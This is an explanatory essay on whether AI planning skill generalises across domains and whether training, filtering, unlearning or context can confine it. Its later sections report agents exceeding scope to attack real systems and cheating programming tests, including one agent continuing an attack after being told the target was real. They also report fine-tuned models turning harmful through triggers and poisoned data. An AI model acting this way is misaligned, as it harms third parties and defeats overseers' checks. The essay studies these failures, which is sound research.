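GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition rose to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. That few examples could hardly teach addition from nothing, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the skill. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model. They also acknowledged that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, since its sums have more digits on average, and that people under time pressure might also do worse in it.

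Reasoning models newer than GPT-4 still had trouble with unusual number bases in 2026. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four combinations, with an average of 40% of problems unsolved after all 32 attempts. Some of this difficulty must come from the length of the multiplications rather than from the base.

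The smallest model could do three-digit base-7 sums, but not reliably. It got only 8% of them right on its first attempt but solved 98% at least once in 32 attempts. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, which looks much more like a lack of skill.

An override can be hard to spot from the answer alone. Suppose a model has to add 66 and 50 in base 7 and answers 116, the base-10 sum. The correct answer is 146, but 116 looks plausible because it has no digit above 6 and is therefore a valid base-7 number.

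### When plus means minus

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a test that can distinguish models that lack the skill to apply given rules from models whose learned habits override those rules. They gave 11 models short programs and formal rules defining every symbol, then asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, the symbols had their ordinary meanings. In another, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. Another version replaced the symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models have rarely seen.

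Both altered versions require a model to apply unfamiliar rules, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that can get in the way. If a model does well with the new symbols and badly with the swapped ones, missing skill can't be the main reason. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
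| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most models could match a formal rule to its description in plain words almost every time, so they knew the notation. QwQ, an open reasoning model, handled new symbols well but almost always failed when plus meant minus. But it scored 71% on such swapped meanings when the rules were written in a different notation, with fewer and larger steps.

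This is a small test of whether habits from training persist when they get in the way of a task, a question on which Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott disagree. Most of the models often followed a habit instead of an explicit instruction, as MacDermott would expect. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction almost every time, which fits Gillen's view that a capable enough system overrides its habits.

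Even Gemini did much worse on long programs. The researchers generated tangled code with a program, typically about 800 lines at a time. Gemini scored 69% with ordinary meanings, 39% with swapped ones and 47% with new symbols. Replacing the familiar symbols with new ones helped only a little here, so the main problem was probably applying unfamiliar rules over so many steps. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, scoring 55%, 17% and 23%.

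In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), models only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as dividing by zero, and name the rule it broke. Open coding models still relied on familiar meanings and did especially poorly when the rules changed. The need to write a long answer therefore can't explain all of these failures.

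### Rules that nobody states

Models do worse when they must also infer the new rule. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed arithmetic in nine ways, such as reversing the digits of every number or adding a fixed amount to each result. Qwen2.5 72B solved 82% of the problems when told the rule but only 51% when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples, so it could apply many of the rules that it failed to infer.

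GPT-5 was much better at finding them, getting 74% right after eight examples and 88% after 512. With no examples or explanation, every model scored about 20% or less, because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the problems.

Models also made different kinds of mistakes as they saw more examples. At first they mostly gave the ordinary answer, which suggests that the familiar rule overrode the new one. With more examples, they increasingly tried to apply a new rule and got it wrong, which suggests they lacked the skill. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 adapted for maths did not improve with more examples, though the general version did.

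ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, also removes the worked examples. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, and the player has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by playing. It is a natural test of intelligence as François Chollet defines it, since the player has to acquire a new skill from little experience.

A model can fail such a game by exploring badly, drawing the wrong conclusions from what it sees, or planning badly once it knows the rules. A tester could separate these causes by telling a second copy of the model the rules, as O'Brien and colleagues did with arithmetic. If that copy wins easily, the first copy's planning wasn't the problem.

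### Two models with very narrow training

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on an artificial task with two operations, so that they would know exactly what the models had practised. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

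The models were perfect on the combinations of operations they were trained on. But when trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth, they got the whole solution right only 0.01% of the time. They always failed when the test included an operation that wasn't in their training. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or removed letters to match the training length. Inserting a stray symbol into the question also made the models perform worse.

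In one case, the models got every answer right but used the wrong steps. They had been trained to change the letters and then shift them, and the test asked for the reverse order. They still wrote out the steps in the trained order. Both orders give the same result, so marking only the answers would have missed the error.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on how large a model's average error can be on new problems:

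test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

B is the largest possible error on a single problem, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training distribution, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap.

The formula fits their view that reasoning gets worse as tasks move away from training, but doesn't prove it. If Δ is 1, the right-hand side is at least 2B, which is twice the largest error a model could make, so the formula allows any result, including a perfect score.

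*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026) describes an even stranger failure, in a small language model that Aatish Bhatia trained on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it couldn't have memorised the solutions.

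But when Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from being solved, it made several wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had probably never started from one. But every training solution that needed any moves must have passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had practised the last move about a million times, almost always after a long string of earlier moves. It had the skill to finish a long solution but couldn't use it when the board started near the end, which looks easier to a person.

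### What do small models show about large ones?

These experiments show that a model can solve new problems almost perfectly, with its steps written out, and still lack a general method. They don't test whether varied training produces one. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, a planner is worthwhile only when there are many situations. Bhatia's model was trained on one puzzle, and Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on little more than two operations, so we would expect narrow habits if the argument for general planning is right.

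Size alone doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, that they fine-tuned on the letter task. The existing models had much broader training, so their results are better evidence about large models. But fine-tuning on such a narrow task may have taught them to repeat the practised pattern even where they could have done something else.

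The post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes how leading models from early 2025 failed at simple tasks such as a sliding puzzle. Its author had no doubt that training on these tasks would fix the failures, but worried that if all the models' other training hadn't prepared them for tasks this simple, they might not be able to reason about anything really new.

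This argument depends on treating failure at a task as a failure of reasoning in general, but a system can plan well and still fail because it lacks one basic skill. A sliding puzzle, for example, requires planning, but it also requires keeping track of where every tile is, which may be much harder for a model that works through text.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), researchers altered a model's weights to remove memorised material. The model became much worse at arithmetic but could still reason logically. On one school maths problem, it wrote exactly the same reasoning as before and got only the calculation wrong. Scoring based on final answers would count this as a failure to reason.

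### The "illusion of thinking"

In Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the best-known criticism of reasoning models, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 puzzles of increasing difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse, so not knowing the method wasn't the cause.

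In his reply *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the test had caused many of the failures. A tower of n rings takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 rings. The models had to write out every move, which can exceed their output limit. Models could write a short program to print the moves when Lawsen asked for that instead. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The test counted every answer to these as a failure.

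The reply doesn't explain why the models were already failing at about ten rings, where the 1,023-move solution would fit within their limits. A small error rate could cause this, as it can in a cyberattack with many steps. A model that makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time will solve about 86% of five-ring towers, which take 31 moves, but fewer than 1% of ten-ring towers.

However, accumulated errors can't explain why Claude could solve a tower puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few river puzzles of that size. This contrast is better evidence than the collapse itself that skill is tied to training, although the river puzzle also has more complicated rules.

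Whatever its cause, the collapse was a poor predictor of how well reasoning models would do in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that such models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a general OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt. These successes show that a model can find a difficult proof even if it can't carry out a thousand simple moves without an error.

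### Which failures remain?

Overrides in short tasks have become much rarer in the best models. When the symbols swapped meanings, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got 3% of the short programs right even when it reasoned step by step, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98%. Leading models have also become better at inferring unstated rules, at least in arithmetic.

The best models that Thimmaiah and colleagues tested still had difficulty with long tasks that used unfamiliar rules. Those models are from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Smaller open models still struggle with unusual number bases and changed symbols.

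Leading models also still have some odd gaps. August (2026), in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, reports that they were very bad at jigsaws in July 2026. These were one writer's informal tests, and the models may have had more trouble seeing the pieces than planning where to put them.

Unfamiliarity is a weak way to confine a model, because very little data can be enough to overcome it. Sixteen examples in a prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. In the letter experiments, the models quickly learned a new combination when it made up only about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples.

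These failures also don't follow the boundaries between domains. Base-9 addition is still arithmetic, and a nearly solved board is still the 15 puzzle. A tax assistant might therefore write a good marketing campaign, because its training text included many, but make a mistake about tax when a new law reverses a familiar rule. It could explain the new law correctly and then apply the old rule.

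## Can a strong reasoner be built, or cut down, to serve only one domain?

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, became better than any person at chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither can do anything else, so a system can be very strong in one domain and useless outside it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a report from an international conference, gives protein folding as its example of high intelligence in a narrow domain, and lists "domain-scoped" systems as a direction for safety research. It is much less clear whether anyone could build such a system for tax advice or scientific research.

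### Strong systems in closed domains

AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and random moves, played millions of games against itself and learned from who won. This worked because the rules are fixed, so a computer can simulate any number of games and check every result. Protein folding is much harder to simulate and check, so AlphaFold learned from the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins that laboratories had worked out over decades.

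DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The learning method was general, but a copy trained on Go could not play chess. Neither these copies nor Deep Blue had a broad skill to confine, so they can't show whether a broadly trained planner would stay in one domain.

Tax advice is hard to confine to one domain because a client may mention a divorce, a flooded warehouse or a cousin in Portugal, and the adviser has to understand all of it. The obvious way to build a model that can do this is to train it on text about nearly everything. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that the best models at maths and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. Developers who want a specialist model usually fine-tune a general one, which leaves most of its other knowledge in place.

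### Why a narrow skill may need broader practice

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can always learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone, using an artificial task about *parity* (whether a number is odd or even).

In the string 101100101, subtask A is to decide whether positions 1, 4 and 6 contain an odd number of ones, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. They hold 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. Subtask B is to do the same for positions 2, 5 and 9, which hold 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. A composite task is to do this for all six positions together. They contain three ones, so the answer is 1. Anyone who has solved A and B can get this by combining the two answers, since an even number plus an odd number is odd.

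Extra digits at the start of each string indicate which subtasks apply. The network isn't given the relevant positions and has to learn them from examples with correct answers.

The main experiment used strings of 64 digits and four subtasks with four positions each, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Even a network that uses 15 of the 16 correct positions does no better than guessing.

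Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

The successful networks probably succeeded by solving the subtasks in their first layer and combining the answers in their second. That would explain why networks with only one hidden layer did worse. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite task, and those took much longer. But even the one-layer networks did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the mixture must also have helped in some other way.

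Michaud and colleagues stress that their task is "fairly contrived", and that nobody knows how often real tasks behave like this. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need to train on a library of text. The subtasks are also simple parts of the composite task, so they arguably belong to the same domain. The experiment shows that training on only the hardest problems in a domain can fail, but not that a model for tax advice has to learn an unrelated skill such as chess. Still, if the simple parts of tax advice include reading, arithmetic and planning, a developer who trains a model on them has already made a fairly general system.

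### Cutting skills out of a network

Another approach is to train a general network and then remove what it doesn't need. *Pruning* deletes parts of a network, such as individual neurons (its small computing units). Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep one composite task while removing the other. They scored each neuron by how much the error on the wanted task changed without it:

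score = | average error with the neuron − average error without it |

Then they deleted neurons, starting with the lowest scores. Performance on the wanted task soon fell, but a little further training on that task restored it. That training often also brought back part of the unwanted skill, although it included no examples of it. The two skills were *entangled*, meaning that they used some of the same neurons. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping different skills in different places. The amount of overlap varied with the network's random starting values, and in some networks deleting neurons removed the unwanted skill completely.

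The researchers got cleaner results by adding a penalty, a form of *regularisation*, before pruning. They trained the network further on the wanted task to minimise

error on the wanted task + λ × (total size of all neurons)

The size of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 has a size of 5. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies until a neuron's size is exactly zero, so training tends to shrink away any neuron that doesn't help with the wanted task. After this step, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and further training on that skill no longer revived the other skill.

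They also tried to turn a general language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into a smaller model specialized in Python programming. Pruning it and then training it on Python worked better than training a small model from scratch or using *distillation*, in which a new small model learns to copy a larger one's predictions. The penalty was less useful here than simply pruning and retraining.

Deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them by their estimated importance for Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that the method could find. The pruned models were good at Python, but the researchers didn't test them on anything else, so the models may still have been good at other things.

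### Leaving a subject out of the training text

Developers can try to prevent a skill from forming by removing a subject from the text a model learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their strictest filter removed all documents with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version had a second model check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

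On questions about the removed subject that gave no answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss in other subjects. They also stayed weak in the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about that subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single words and phrases so a model could still learn from the rest of a document. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computing power. One of the filtered models, when asked about bone cysts, replied that they were "a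 type of bacteria". The largest model was slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects.

A leaky filter can achieve much less than its removal rate suggests. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured the effect of training on only a share s of the examples of a skill. For replies to check in chess, and for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model, the results closely followed

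odds of success = s × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − s) × (odds with none)

where the three models compared are equally good at everything else. Suppose a chess model trained on every example answers a check legally with odds of 50 to 1, and one trained on none has even odds. If a tenth of the examples get past the filter, the odds are 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1, or 5.9 to 1. The model answers legally about 86% of the time, so a filter that removes 90% of the examples lowers its success rate only from 98% to 86%. Other skills followed a similar formula, but with an adjustment for each skill.

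*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle examples that a filter misses. The researchers set aside part of the network for an unwanted subject from the start. Examples labelled as that subject can change only this part. Unlabelled examples of the subject also tend to change mostly this part, because it already handles similar material. After training, the researchers set it to zero. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, though training on general knowledge took about 6% more computing.

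This technique avoids some of the entanglement that made pruning difficult, but separation can harm a model's performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to use a similar method to keep memorised passages in their own neurons. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them did further damage.

### Making a trained model forget

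*Unlearning* means trying to remove knowledge from a trained model. Developers usually list what the model should forget, but a company that wants a specialist may find it easier to list what the model should keep. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) takes this second approach.

They let a model write text on whatever subjects it produced and trained it to treat every possible next token in that text as equally likely, which amounts to having no idea what comes next. At the same time, they trained it normally on medical questions and answers. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had these scores before and after, in per cent:

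| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests of medical knowledge (average) | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.3 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 77.3 | 64.2 |
| MMLU (mixed subjects) | 44.2 | 23.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.3 | 0.4 |

The model kept nearly all of its medical knowledge but lost almost all of its school maths. It also kept some science knowledge and common sense about the physical world, judged against guessing, which would score 25% on ARC-Easy and MMLU and 50% on PIQA. A smaller model trained in the same way could still answer some questions outside its domain, but many of these were about health or biology, so the domain's boundary was blurred. Losing maths could also matter within medicine, for example when a doctor asks about a dose, but the medical tests contained little calculation.

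Sasaki and colleagues also tried to train a specialist from scratch on the retained material alone. The model never learned to produce usable language and scored close to zero. As in the parity experiment, material from the narrow domain wasn't enough to learn the skill.

Material a model has been made to forget can often be recovered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard hardest to remove from a downloadable model.

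### Missing facts or missing ability?

A model that fails an exam in a subject may only lack the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions on the removed biology. In one version, the prompt included a research paper summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on this version, so they could still read a passage about the subject and use it, even though filtering had removed the facts.

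This is only a small test of reasoning, because the researchers wrote the questions so that someone with no training in biology could easily answer them from the summary. A filtered model might still be unable to plan a long project in the subject, even with textbooks to consult. O'Brien and colleagues also tried *circuit breaking*, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. Models trained this way did poorly even when the text they were given contained the answer. So training can interfere with a model's use of information as well as its storage, though the effect may not last.

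Marosi and Antal show more directly that a chess model can apply what it has learned about good moves to a kind of position it never saw in training. They trained some models on games in which no check ever occurs, then gave them positions from other games where a king was in check. Among the legal replies, these models' top choice matched the human player's move 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

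The models had learned much less about the rule that a player must deal with a check at once. A related model had replies to check in its input but was never trained to predict them, and it gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. With further training on the missing examples, it quickly got better at applying the rule, while its ranking of the legal moves stayed about the same. In general, such models learned the rule with less than 1% of the examples a new model would need, or at most 7.5% counting a warm-up stage.

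The researchers tested whether this saving was specific to the real rule by inventing a scrambled rule that was equally hard for new models to learn. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so the saving came largely from what they had already learned about checks from ordinary chess. But training on one kind of reply didn't carry over to another. A model trained to answer checks from knights became no better at blocking an attack with another piece.

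An experiment with a whole programming language gave a similar result. The researchers removed 97% of the documents about Rust from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. Only 18% of its Rust programs compiled (could be turned into runnable code), compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of its original training, the filtered model reached 37%, compared with 41% for the other model. The filtered model had presumably learned a lot about programming from other languages.

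These results help explain why filtering can look both more and less effective as models improve. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones in the removed subject. Marosi and Antal found this too, but also that the better a model was at everything else, the less data it needed to catch up.

Filters also select text by subject, and reasoning has no subject of its own. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter removes text related to medical knowledge, but that other text may contribute to medical skill without mentioning medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that come from a few documents. Nobody could find and remove every text that teaches a model to split a problem into parts.

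### The case for bounded AI

In early 2025, some AI safety researchers proposed *bounded AI* as an alternative to systems that are good at everything. They were considering the possibility that nobody will slow AI development much or learn to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. Developers could then aim for systems strong enough in a few domains to deliver many of the benefits of superintelligence but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. People would also have to be able to interrupt such a system before its effects became unacceptable.

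AlphaFold is the proposal's main existing example, since it helps biologists greatly and can't cause a catastrophe on its own. A model for drug research also has no obvious need to know about politics or how to persuade people. Supporters also pointed out that language models had uneven abilities and needed a lot of human work before they were useful in a new job, so they were already somewhat bounded without developers trying to limit them. This argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks without help.

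Supporters of the proposal accept that it has limits. Developers have to understand a domain well enough to bound a system's effects inside it, which rules out giving a system all of AI safety research, though perhaps not some parts of it. In medical research and some kinds of software engineering, useful abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones. The restrictions also have to cover the whole system, including any tools the model uses.

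One critic doubted that useful bounded systems would stop anyone from building unbounded ones, since many companies and countries would still be able to and one of them eventually would. On this view, bounded AI helps only if it can do something decisive to prevent unbounded AI from being built. A supporter partly agreed, but replied that people's views of the risks and benefits depend on what kinds of AI are already in wide use.

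The same critic thought it would be ideal to have an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain and badly about general problems, such as how to take over the world. But the critic said that, at the current level of understanding, it seems hard to get the narrow skill without the general one. Supporters treat this as an open question. They note that *g* suggests a common core of human intelligence, but that some people have a specific difficulty with reading or arithmetic and are otherwise as capable as anyone else. An AI system might be designed to have similar gaps.

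Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's generality comes from many separate circuits for particular tasks or from a single algorithm that works on everything. If it comes from separate circuits, it should be possible in principle to move the useful ones into a strong specialist. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to make. Filtering experiments have mostly removed facts, which could be separable in either case.

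A better test would be to take a model that plans well but was trained on text with marketing filtered out, give it a good marketing textbook, and ask it to plan a campaign. A poor campaign would show that the model's ability is really limited, while a good one would show that anyone with the textbook could undo the confinement.

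## If the skill is general, can context keep an agent within one domain?

Suppose an accounting firm's tax assistant can plan a marketing campaign as well as a tax return, and readily comes up with the idea of a campaign. Neither its ability nor the range of options it considers confines it to tax work, so only its context can. Whether it stays with tax work then depends on its instructions, its goal, the information it has and the habits it learned in training.

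### What is left to set the bounds

The simplest bound is an instruction, such as "Help only with tax." An instruction can fail when it doesn't clearly cover a case. For example, a letter reminding clients of the deadline is arguably both tax work and marketing. Instructions can also lose their effect during long or difficult work. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents broke more constraints when tasks were longer or tools were unreliable. Trip-planning agents could still produce itineraries that looked workable, but they increasingly missed the user's explicit requirements.

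A goal keeps the assistant in tax only while tax work can achieve it, and the wording of the goal may matter too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has two versions of every task. One demands a result, such as a statistically significant finding, and the other only mentions that the result would be useful. The files, tools and rules are identical, so any difference in how often agents break the rules comes from the wording.

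The firm can also withhold information that a campaign would need, such as which clients read their email, but this stops working if the assistant can look the information up or work it out. Wrong information is another danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

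Finally, training can give the assistant a habit, such as passing marketing questions to a colleague. The habit is stored in the network, so the firm doesn't have to restate it in every prompt. But it can fail if a new situation doesn't trigger it, or if it conflicts with a stronger habit. Researchers have measured how far trained habits spread, mostly using bad ones.

### Bad habits that spread from code

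In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were harmful, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks, so the behavior spread well beyond code but was still most common in contexts similar to its training.

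A trigger can confine the same habit to prompts that contain it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with an unusual marker in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions only when the marker was present. It had learned when the habit applied from the contrast between the two sets.

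Training data can create a trigger by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were harmful when the prompt told it to format them as a piece of Python text.

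In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These results are partly encouraging for a company that wants a confined assistant, because they show that training can tie an inclination to a setting. But the boundary may follow a format, such as Python text, rather than the subject the company intended. An assistant that learned to stick to tax in chat might not do so when it works through a folder of spreadsheets. Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar case at Anthropic, where a model learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up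 to 70% of it remained in some tests of agent tasks.

### Changing how far a habit spreads

*Inoculation prompting* limits the spread of a habit by changing the prompts used in training. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model picked up both habits and showed them on other subjects too. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish" and later prompts did not, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. The researchers think the line made the Spanish less surprising, so training changed the model's general behaviour less.

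Another test of this method used insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the model's harmful answers to other questions. The model still wrote insecure code, even when prompted without that line. The wording of a training prompt can therefore limit how far a habit spreads without removing it.

However, inoculation may only hide the wider effects until a trigger appears in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that made GPT-4.1 give its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used a certain format. They then trained ten models on the same data with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave the name at most 1% of the time without the line in the prompt, but close to 100% of the time with it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters set off the behaviour in some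 models.

Such triggers were usually weaker when models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, both of which are closer to the reinforcement learning that companies use. Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in its training, but its tests didn't include the inoculation prompt, which might have acted as a trigger.

### Cheating learned from teammates

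An agent can also pick up a habit while it works, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone and 94% of the time when it saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

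Some agents then got a second problem, without access to teammates' work. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. A firm could therefore remove most of the effect by starting a new conversation. Both problems were in programming, so the cheating carried over to a new task, but the experiment did not test a new domain.

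A teammate's cheat might show an agent a method it hadn't thought of, which would remove a limit of consideration. It might also suggest that cheating is acceptable, which would remove a limit of context.

Vaid found evidence that context can lead agents to cheat both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them a method that works. One extra sentence, saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, led agents who had seen no cheat to cheat in 30 of 68 cases, compared with four of 68 without it. But 68% of agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the teammate. These agents had little reason to think the cheat was allowed, but they had a method that worked.

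### Inclination is different from ability

These experiments mainly showed an inclination spreading across domains, rather than an ability. GPT-4o could presumably have given dangerous medical advice before being trained on insecure code. The training made it more likely to give such advice, but there is no reason to think it learned any medicine. By contrast, when maths practice makes a model better at programming, an ability spreads, though the model may be no more inclined to write programs that nobody asked for.

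An agent's skills and tendencies can spread to other domains independently. A tax assistant might become good at marketing through tax practice but never start a campaign on its own. Another might learn to cut corners on tax returns and then do the same in marketing, while still being bad at marketing.

Developers can use this difference. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues changed training prompts to ask for the behaviour they didn't want, such as code that works only on the supplied tests. In four settings, models learned less of that behaviour without losing much of the ability the training was meant to teach.

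Neither emergent misalignment nor cheating among teammates is evidence that planning skill is general, because a model could have a separate planner for every subject and still pick up a broad tendency to cheat. But if planning skill is general, confinement depends much more on the agent's inclinations, because it could carry out a plan in another domain whenever it was inclined to.

### When the agent has the facts

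During a security test run by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model had described the project's maintainer as simulated, so an obvious remedy would be to tell it that the maintainer was real.

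Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether added context would stop the model's attack in a simulated replay without internet access. They added up to 16 notes to a summary of the model's earlier work, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 notes. When the researchers asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

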